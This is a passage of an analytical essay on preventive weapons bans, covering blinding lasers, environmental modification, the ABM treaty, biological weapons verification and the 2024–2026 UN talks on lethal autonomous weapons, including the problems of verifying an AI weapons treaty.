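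The negotiations centred on that phrase. France took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", while Britain preferred "primarily". The Americans said the phrase also covered a weapon for which blinding was only one of several functions. The ICRC pushed to have that meaning written into the text, and the final protocol bans laser weapons designed to blind permanently "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". A manufacturer therefore can't escape the ban by giving the weapon a second use, as the makers of gas shells could in 1914.

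The ban is still narrow. It doesn't cover accidental blinding by range-finders, though armies must take feasible precautions against it. It allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily or are aimed at optical equipment. A laser aimed at a camera may damage only the camera, but one aimed at binoculars passes through them into the user's eyes. Doswald-Beck argues that such blinding would be deliberate and therefore illegal, but a government could read the exemption differently. She also points out that a laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. Whether a dazzler is legal depends on what its designers intended as well as on the power of the beam. Human Rights Watch warned in 1995 that the Pentagon's new policy might leave many blinding lasers unrestricted for similar reasons.

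Ten states wanted to ban production too. Four states objected that a production ban would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate, so the protocol covers only use and transfer. Governments adopted it on 13 October 1995, and it entered into force on 30 July 1998, according to lagen.nu.

The Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser before the conference had finished, and Norinco appears to have withdrawn its product. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth wrote that no armed forces had fielded blinding lasers, though many could have built them. This is better evidence that a preventive ban can work than there is for most treaties, because the Acronym Institute described the weapons as "on the verge of large-scale production". But armies did not give up very much, since they could still dazzle or shoot an enemy.

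*New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996), a law-review article, calls this the first time in more than 100 years that the use of a specific weapon was banned before the weapon was widely deployed. The gas shell declaration of 1899 is a counterexample, though it does not help the case for preventive bans.

### Changing the weather

From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft secretly seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route to its forces in the south, to lengthen the rainy season and turn the roads to mud. Journalists exposed the operation, and in 1972 the US government renounced the use of the environment for hostile purposes. The Senate called for a treaty. The Environmental Modification Convention, which opened for signature in 1977, bans the hostile use of environmental modification techniques that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects".

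The negotiators recorded what they meant by those words:

- "widespread" means several hundred square kilometres;
- "long-lasting" means a period of months, or about a season;
- "severe" means serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets.

Any one of these is enough. The environmental rule in Additional Protocol I has a much higher threshold because damage must meet three similar conditions at once.

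Even the convention's lower threshold excludes a lot. Causing a storm that flooded 50 square kilometres for a week would break the rule only if somebody judged the harm severe. The cloud seeding over Vietnam covered a large enough area, but it might not have broken the rule. The convention covers only techniques used to cause "destruction, damage or injury" to another party, and a government could say that mud on a supply road was none of those.

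A ban defined by effects can cover methods that nobody has invented, such as artificial earthquakes and steered hurricanes. But investigators can't establish a breach until the harm has happened, and then they must prove that it wasn't natural. Scharre and Lamberth rate the convention a success because militaries have not developed such weapons. However, it hasn't faced a hard test, since nobody has shown that an army could produce a hurricane in a chosen place.

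### Covering weapons nobody has invented

Limits on a weapon's physical features are the easiest to check, as the treaty on cluster munitions shows, but they quickly become outdated. In 1868 European governments banned explosive bullets weighing less than 400 grams, because Russia had developed one that would burst inside a person. Armies now routinely fire small grenades and other light explosive rounds that violate the wording of that rule, though they still avoid bullets meant to explode in the body. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a preventive ban is more likely to last if it is based on the weapon's purpose. Two treaties of 1972 tried different ways of covering future technology.

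The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to a few missile defences at fixed sites on land. Both governments feared that large defences would push the other side to build more missiles to get through them. The treaty defined a missile defence system by its function and described it as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V banned both sides from developing, testing or deploying such systems in space, at sea, in the air or on vehicles.

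The negotiators knew that lasers might one day replace interceptors. In an annex called Agreed Statement D, they agreed that if systems "based on other physical principles" appeared, the two sides would discuss specific limits on them and adopt those limits by amending the treaty.

In 1983 President Reagan started a programme to defend the United States with weapons in space, including lasers. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such weapons. The argument came from Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, who reasoned that Agreed Statement D would have been unnecessary if the treaty's definition already covered future technology. He concluded that the definition covered only the three devices it listed, so Article V did not apply to lasers, and that Statement D restricted only their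 deployment.

Most of the American negotiators disagreed, including Gerard Smith, who had led the delegation. On their reading, the word "currently" showed that the list was only an example, so Article V banned space-based defences of every kind. Statement D was still needed for a fixed land-based laser, which Article V did not mention. Each side could develop and test one, but not deploy it without a further agreement.

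The negotiators' reading is more convincing because it gives every provision an effect and the word "currently" a purpose. Senator Sam Nunn studied the record and concluded in 1987 that the Senate had approved the treaty on that understanding. The Reagan administration defended its own reading but said it would keep its tests within the negotiators' stricter one, and Congress used its control of funding to enforce that limit. President Clinton's administration formally returned to the stricter reading in 1993. The United States announced in 2001 that it would leave the treaty, because of concern about missiles from North Korea and Iran.

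The dispute arose because two clauses dealt with future technology and neither referred to the other. A sentence in Statement D confirming that Article V still applied would have removed most of Sofaer's argument. A promise to discuss new technology also needs a default rule on whether the technology is legal until the talks succeed. Without one, a state that wants to build the weapon has little reason to finish the talks.

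The Biological Weapons Convention does not need to be amended when technology changes. It forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This wording covers engineered germs made for war, although biologists learned to splice genes only in the early 1970s. It also lets a laboratory grow anthrax to test a vaccine, so anyone checking compliance has to work out what a laboratory intends to do with its anthrax.

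### Checking compliance

The convention includes no inspections. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside an apparently civilian network of laboratories and factories. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, but in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

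Inspections would have made the programme riskier to run, but they might not have exposed it. Suppose a country declares 100 biological laboratories, five of them secretly work on weapons, and inspectors visit ten at random each year. The inspectors have a 42 percent chance of visiting at least one of the five in the first year, and a 93 percent chance within five years. But a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. If inspectors recognise the secret work on only one visit in five, their chance of finding the weapons work within five years drops to about 40 percent. A government would also probably leave its worst laboratory off the list.

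Negotiators worked on an inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected their draft. It argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. Any intrusive inspection carries a similar risk, because information that reassures a rival can also show the rival where to attack. In the talks on a 1971 treaty that bans nuclear weapons on the seabed, the Soviet Union wanted every installation there open to inspectors. The United States refused, partly because inspectors would have gained access to its other military equipment on the ocean floor. The two sides agreed to rely on their own observation.

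A treaty can sometimes avoid inspections by banning only what its parties can detect from a distance. The best example is the partial test ban of 1963, though it was not preventive, since nuclear tests had already done harm. Castle Bravo had spread fallout across the Pacific, and Starfish Prime had damaged satellites. The negotiating governments first wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but small underground explosions were hard to distinguish from earthquakes without visiting the site. The Soviet Union offered two or three inspections a year, and the United States wanted at least seven. They settled for banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect with its own instruments.

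The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. It did much less to slow the development of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each set off more nuclear explosions after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground.

Another method is to ban something visible instead of the thing that worries people. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including those without nuclear warheads. Satellites and inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can tell which ones carry nuclear warheads. But such a ban also requires states to give up conventional missiles they might want. The treaty lasted until 2019, when both countries left after Russia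 had tested a forbidden missile.

Most non-nuclear arms control has had little formal verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two other major ones since 1945: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its parties have since abandoned. According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), states without an outside authority to punish violations generally rely on reciprocity, where each complies as long as the others do. Reciprocity worked for gas in the Second World War because soldiers would have noticed a gas attack at once, but it did little to stop secret laboratories.

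### A survey of 44 attempts

Scharre and Lamberth include these cases in a wider survey of 44 entries, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the cluster munitions treaty of 2008. They rate 25 as successful or mostly successful, four as partly successful, six as short-lived or later collapsed, and six as failures. The outcomes of the other three are unknown.

In their explanation, states weigh how horrible or destabilising a weapon seems against its military value, and military value counts for most. That is why states gave up poison gas but kept nuclear weapons, which are far worse. Whether restraint then lasts depends on four conditions: the rule is clear, armies can obey it, each side can see whether the others obey it, and only a few states have to agree. Whether the rule is legally binding matters little, since states have broken binding treaties and kept to unwritten understandings,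 such as the American and Soviet restraint over anti-satellite weapons.

The history of submarines shows why armed forces must be able to obey the rules on a weapon. Russia proposed banning them in 1899, but other governments were divided, and many thought submarines would be useful only for defending coasts. Submarines instead came under the laws of naval war, which required a warship to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to get its crew to safety. A submarine had no room for another ship's crew, and surfacing to give a warning made it easy to ram or shell. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to ram submarines. In both world wars, Germany largely followed the rules at first but later sank ships without warning.

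The survey also suggests that bans on a whole weapon last better than rules about when to use it. The table marks three entries as regulating use. The rules for submarines and the original 1980 CCW rules for land mines failed, while the rules for incendiary weapons had mixed results.

The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. About 60 percent of the attempts with a known outcome succeeded. If rules on use were as likely to succeed as the other attempts, there would still be about a 6 percent chance of three in a row failing. The cases are also not independent, since later treaties copy earlier ones and the same few governments negotiated many of them.

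Another weakness is that Scharre and Lamberth rated the success of each case themselves, already knowing how it had ended. They call the Biological Weapons Convention "generally successful, with some exceptions", although one exception was a huge programme run by one of the treaty's main sponsors. Military value is especially hard to rate fairly, since raters may call a weapon valuable just because states refused to give it up. A fair test would use opinions from before the ban, but those can be badly wrong, as they were about submarines.

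Several of the successes may have needed no treaty, since no army was close to putting weapons on the moon or causing earthquakes. The survey also leaves out most of the weapons that nobody tried to restrict, so its success rate is weak evidence of how a newly proposed ban would do. The factors are more useful as a list of questions to ask about a draft treaty. The blinding lasers protocol, for example, did well on clarity and on military value, because armies had other ways to get the same result, but badly on verification.

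### The case against banning early

Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American naval officer, refused to support the ban on gas shells in 1899. He said that no country had a working gas shell yet, so the delegates would be voting in ignorance. He also doubted that gas was crueller than torpedoing a ship at night and leaving hundreds of sailors to drown.

Mahan was right that the delegates knew little. They also banned expanding bullets, which widen in the body and cause worse wounds. Police forces now prefer these bullets because they stop an attacker more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. More than 120 years later, armies still generally avoid them, so a ban based on a doubtful judgement can be hard to undo.

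But waiting for evidence means waiting until the weapon has harmed people, and by then, as Collingridge warned, it is much harder to control. A compromise would be a permanent ban with regular reviews. Unlike the balloon declaration, it would stay in force unless governments agreed to change it, so a state that wanted the weapon would have to make its case to the others.

Bans can work even on weapons that have military value, though there is some truth in the sceptics' claim that they work only on weapons nobody wants. Gas is still useful, if only because it forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. Most armies have given it up anyway. A ban can also persuade armies to give up a moderately useful weapon by assuring each of them that its rivals are doing the same.

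The argument that blinding is better than killing is harder to dismiss, because a ban on a less lethal weapon could lead soldiers to use a deadlier one. But it assumes that an army would fire lasers instead of bullets. An army with both would probably use both, and a blinded soldier can't take cover from the bullets. The ICRC also expected the lasers to spread widely because they were small arms.

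The most serious objection is that an unverified ban disarms honest states and leaves cheats with the weapon. How much this matters depends on whether a state needs the banned weapon to defend itself against a cheat. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because it could deter a biological attack by other means, including nuclear weapons. The secret Soviet programme was a grave danger, but vaccines and early detection were more likely to protect people from it than American biological weapons, which would have offered no protection. If the only good defence against a weapon is the same weapon, as some people argue about autonomous weapons, an unverified ban is much riskier.

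## International rules on military AI

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The law of war applies to them as it does to any other weapon, and for more than a decade governments have argued in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, about whether autonomous weapons need their own rules. In 2026 those governments agreed for the first time on a definition and on a list of possible elements for a future agreement. But the United States and Russia still oppose a binding treaty, and because the convention works by consensus, either can block one there.

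### The talks up to 2025

The CCW's parties took up the subject in 2013 and later referred it to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which began work in 2017 and adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, an article from the US military academy at West Point, notes that the United States helped to draft the principles. Under them, the law of war applies in full, and people can't transfer their responsibility for obeying it to a machine.

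Agreement then stalled. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the options that delegations put forward in the following years, from a binding treaty to no new measures. In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument". That phrase let the experts start drafting without deciding whether the result would be a treaty.

The group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed a draft at the second session of 2024 and revised it until September 2026. One version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A government could therefore reject a paragraph in the final week even after tolerating it for two years.

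Meanwhile, support for treaty negotiations was growing. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate. A year later, *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) counted 76, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 parties.

### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The group's text is not binding. It is dated 4 September 2026, although the talks ran into the early hours of the next day.

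A lethal autonomous weapon system is one or more weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Shortly before the group adopted this wording, the chair explained how he understood it, according to the United Nations transcript of that session. He said the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On his reading, a particular formation of targets chosen by the people planning an attack is a "specific group of targets", but a system falls under the definition if the planners choose only a class of targets and the machine finds its own examples.

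The hypothetical drone from the rocket truck clearly qualifies in "hunt" mode, because it attacks any armoured vehicle inside a box on a map. On the chair's reading, it probably qualifies even if the crew only use "strike" mode, because it could still operate in "hunt" mode. Under Directive 3000.09, by contrast, the answer depends partly on how the military intends to use the weapon.

It is less clear which components the definition covers. Earlier drafts required them to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that a weapon can work without, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by the lawyer Aurel Sari, argues that the new phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a network of sensors and computers, a different sensor may find the target each time, so nobody can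 say in advance which components make up the weapon. States might then have to give sensors and analysis software an Article 36 review. The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one. Sari's reading would at least cover software that draws up target lists, which the American directive leaves out.

The text sets out prohibitions for systems that cannot comply with the law of war and restrictions for the rest. The prohibitions add very little, since using such a weapon is already illegal, as the UN General Assembly had reaffirmed in resolution 80/57. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Brazil complained that the final version had weakened the prohibitions and no longer recognised that the law forbids weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Its statement appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*,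 an automatic transcript of the meeting.

**Control.** The text requires "control and human judgment" in order to comply with the law. The draft that delegates had in front of them on 1 September spelled out what this might involve, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026):

- a responsible chain of command;
- limits on the type of target, the time, the area, the scale and the number of attacks;
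- an assurance that only a person can change the targets and the mission;
- a way to deactivate the weapon.

The adopted version keeps what Brazil called a "baseline" of such measures. Panama regretted that this version lacks practical guidance on exercising judgment and control. France said some points still needed work, including the limits on a system changing its own mission.

**Testing and review.** People must be able to understand how a system will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances, but the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The omission matters for weapons like the truck, whose image classifier mistook ambulances for military vehicles far more often in a town than in the desert. A duty to make the weapon reliable would give critics grounds to object to using it in the town, but a duty to understand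 it may not, because an army that knows both error rates understands its weapon.

The text also covers legal reviews, but the group could not agree on when a modified system needs a new review, and it left out the technical details of testing. For software, these are the most important questions. Observers had raised them in January. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) recorded complaints that the draft treated reviews, testing and training as recommendations, and calls for it to require new training and technical support whenever developers modified an AI system.

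The late changes also removed references to design and development, which is a serious gap because a buyer has the most influence over a weapon at those stages. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute made the same point about procurement in a briefing, listed among the year's side events by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). It said that procurement is where militaries specify how people and machines will interact.

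Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for the cuts, but the chair made at least one himself, for a reason that had more to do with drafting. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before adoption, records his reason for deleting a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt partly with manufacturing. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" risked weakening duties that states already had.

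Several paragraphs use "must", but Turkey stated for the record that these only restate obligations each state already has. Turkey never joined Additional Protocol I, so on its reading the paragraph on legal reviews does not bind it to the Protocol's duty to conduct them. If other governments read the text the same way, it adds no obligations for any state.

### The November conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November and ended early on 21 November, after a night of talks. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the United States had instead proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

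The conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted governments to finish one by the end of 2026. The new mandate is an advance on the old one because the experts must now produce an instrument, not just a list of its elements. But their recommendation in 2028 will need consensus too, and the mandate doesn't make a binding protocol easier for the United States or Russia to accept.

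### The positions and their reasons

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It said that existing law is enough, that states should decide for themselves how to control their weapons, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The last claim could be true if machines made fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers, but Russia offered no figures. To prove it, a state would have to publish error rates, which negotiators have failed to make anyone measure.

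The United States also prefers national guidelines. It has consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control", and it sought flexibility on human judgment in the September text, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy doesn't prohibit these weapons. At the preparatory meeting, the American delegation asked for several more years of talks, with more sessions and subgroups for legal and technical problems. One of the hard ones is deciding when an update is big enough to need a new legal review. A slow timetable also suits any country that expects to lead in the technology by the time the talks end.

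India worries about stigmatising a technology with peaceful uses. I think Singapore made the best case for patience when it argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build these weapons stayed out.

Austria answered that another round of discussion would not settle what the experts had failed to settle in their last week. It fears that each country will otherwise interpret the law in its own way. New Zealand wants lasting common standards. Switzerland, which also wants a treaty, would accept a mix of binding rules and political promises.

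The Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people directly. ICRC (2026) would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A lorry that soldiers have borrowed is a lawful target only because of how they are using it, which a machine may not be able to tell. The main worry about targeting people is similar. Soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are no longer lawful targets, and Georgia Haines, a Red Cross lawyer, told WGCU that machines may not pick up the signals that show this. After the conference, ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called for a specific ban on anti-personnel systems.

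Campaigners share these aims but want faster action. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol before armies come to depend on the weapons. They warn that algorithms may be biased and that nobody may be held responsible for unlawful killings. They also expect the technology to spread. A police force could in theory program a swarm to kill everyone carrying a poster. The law of war doesn't normally govern policing, which is one reason they objected when the September text narrowed its scope from international law in general to the law of war.

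### Negotiating somewhere else

States tired of the veto have two ways to avoid it. The first, mentioned by Panama, is to use Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. The 70 parties that favour negotiations are already a majority. But the conference would probably also try to work by consensus, so the same objections could block a protocol there.

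The other way is to negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did for the bans on land mines and cluster munitions. Such talks would have plenty of support. In October 2026, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution calling on the CCW's parties to negotiate. allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026) names the five that voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. Nine abstained.

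South Africa wants a treaty but warned against moving the talks out of the CCW, because rival forums might deepen the divisions between states. Whether it is right depends on the rule being negotiated. A ban on weapons that target people could do some good even if the states with the largest armies don't join, because it would stop its members from buying such weapons and might shame others out of using them. Rules on testing or reporting accidents are worth much less if the states with the most autonomous weapons don't take part. Treaty supporters could sensibly use the two years to see whether the CCW can produce rules on testing and reporting, and prepare to take the ban elsewhere if it fails.

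### Promises without a treaty

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on the military use of AI, which more than 50 states have since endorsed. Russia and China have not. It calls on states to:

- have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses;
- define each system's uses and test it for them throughout its life;
- check that systems which learn or update continuously haven't lost critical safety features;
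- be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in an unintended way.

The declaration is more specific about testing and updates than anything the CCW's experts could agree on three years later. It was easier to write because it isn't binding and states that disagreed didn't have to sign. The first version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the version that states endorsed that November left this out.

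In the same month, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 states, including the United States and China, backed the first summit's call to action in The Hague. About as many backed a longer "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of some 85 countries signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Non-binding commitments are supposed to attract the powers that refuse treaties, but support for these among major powers has declined.

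The United States shifted similarly in its General Assembly votes. It supported the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and opposed those of 2025 and 2026. This isn't purely a change of mind, because the texts differ. The 2023 resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views.

Two promises involve only the United States and China. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither promise provides for inspections, but both address dangers that each government has its own reasons to avoid.

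### How far earlier arms control is a guide

Scharre and Lamberth found in their survey that restraint is more likely to last when each side can see whether the others are complying. AI makes this harder in four ways.

**AI is general-purpose.** Software that helps a tractor avoid animals can also help a drone find soldiers. The Biological Weapons Convention dealt with the same problem in biology by banning certain purposes, which left outsiders unsure what Soviet laboratories were doing. A treaty on military AI would presumably also have to regulate what armies do with the technology, and outsiders would have the same difficulty checking.

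**Software is easy to copy.** Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors could watch workers destroy missiles and know that replacing them would take factories and months. A state could delete its targeting software in front of inspectors but keep a copy on a memory stick. If its drones can run the software, it could rearm in an afternoon. The state still has to build, store and transport the drones, so the comparison with missiles fits them better than it fits their software.

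**Updates can undo an inspection.** Suppose a state has 1,000 drones and has secretly loaded forbidden software onto 50 of them. Inspectors who check 50 at random, and can recognise the software, have a better than 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If the state instead waits until they leave and then updates all 1,000 by radio, they have no chance of finding any. A partial remedy is to record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code calculated from the file. Any change to the file would change the code, so inspectors could return and confirm that a drone still carried the approved version without reading the software itself. They would also need to be sure that the drone couldn't load another version in a crisis.

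**Inspectors can't tell how a trained network will behave by examining it.** Someone who opens a sea mine can see the switch that should make it safe, but a trained network is a very large set of numbers, and even its owner may not know how it will behave in fog. Inspectors could test it, but by the 3/n rule they would need thousands of trials to support even a modest claim about its reliability. The owner would also have a good reason to refuse, because a rival that ran thousands of trials on a targeting system would learn how to fool it.

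*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* is more hopeful. It argues that with enough preparation, the problems of verifying an AI treaty could be reduced, largely by monitoring the specialised chips that AI companies use, to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. Monitoring chips may work for the largest models, which need big data centres that use a lot of power, but it helps much less with weapons. A classifier that recognises tanks can be small enough to train on modest equipment and run on a cheap chip inside a drone, and there are too many such chips for inspectors to count.

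### Which breaches could anyone see?

These difficulties affect some rules much more than others:

| Rule | What a breach would be | Could outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Software orders a launch | Almost certainly not beforehand |
| No autonomous attacks on people | A weapon attacks a person whom nobody selected | Sometimes, with a captured weapon or its records |
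| Limits on area and duration | A weapon attacks outside its area or after its time limit | Partly |
| Testing standards | A state fields a weapon it hasn't tested properly | Only if states share test records |
| Incident notification | A state stays silent about an accident | Often, if the accident affects another country |

Compliance with the nuclear rule is the hardest to observe, but it may be the rule states are most likely to keep. Few leaders want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them. The exception is a government that fears a surprise attack will kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that case, though the system reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker. Like the US Senate's draft, the statement by Biden and Xi would still let a president rely on a computer's recommendation, and outside observers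 could not tell how much it influenced the decision.

For attacks on people, investigators would have to show that no operator chose the victim, which is hard to do afterwards. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always reveal how far a human was involved in a particular attack. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters. The drones could attack without a data link to an operator, but the panel didn't establish whether they had chosen their own targets, and experts have argued about the case ever since. A ban on building weapons that recognise and attack people would be easier to check than a ban on using weapons that way, because a captured drone might still contain software trained to find human figures, though its owner could say that the software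 was there to avoid people.

Outsiders can measure how far a weapon is able to travel, but not the limits set in its software. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for 20 minutes can reach any point within 33 kilometres, an area of about 3,500 square kilometres. If its software confined it to 25 square kilometres, outsiders could not tell. If a treaty instead allowed only enough battery for five minutes of flight, the drone could reach about 220 square kilometres, and anyone who captured one could check the battery. This limit is much looser than the software limit, but it would hold even if the software failed. Armies would resist it, because long flights are a large part of what makes such drones useful.

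Testing standards are the closest international equivalent of a procurement safeguard. If governments agreed on a test method, they could exchange summaries of their results without handing over the software. They could start with the voluntary exchanges that the American delegation and India both suggested, about how each state follows the rules. A dishonest government could invent its results, but it would need to falsify records that its own testers and crews depend on. The larger risk is a standard so vague that everyone passes. Weapons makers, for example, measured dud rates on hard, flat ground, where fewer munitions fail.

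Incident notification would require the least of states, and it has a precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at once about any accident or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Both wanted the warning, and neither had to trust the other's engineers. For an AI version, states would have to define which incidents must be reported. If an autonomous boat strays into foreign waters and fires, the victim already knows about the attack, and a prompt call would mainly help to persuade it that the attack was a mistake. An aggressor could make the same call after a deliberate attack. The call would be more believable if the boat then stopped and its owner handed over records of the sensor data the software had received.
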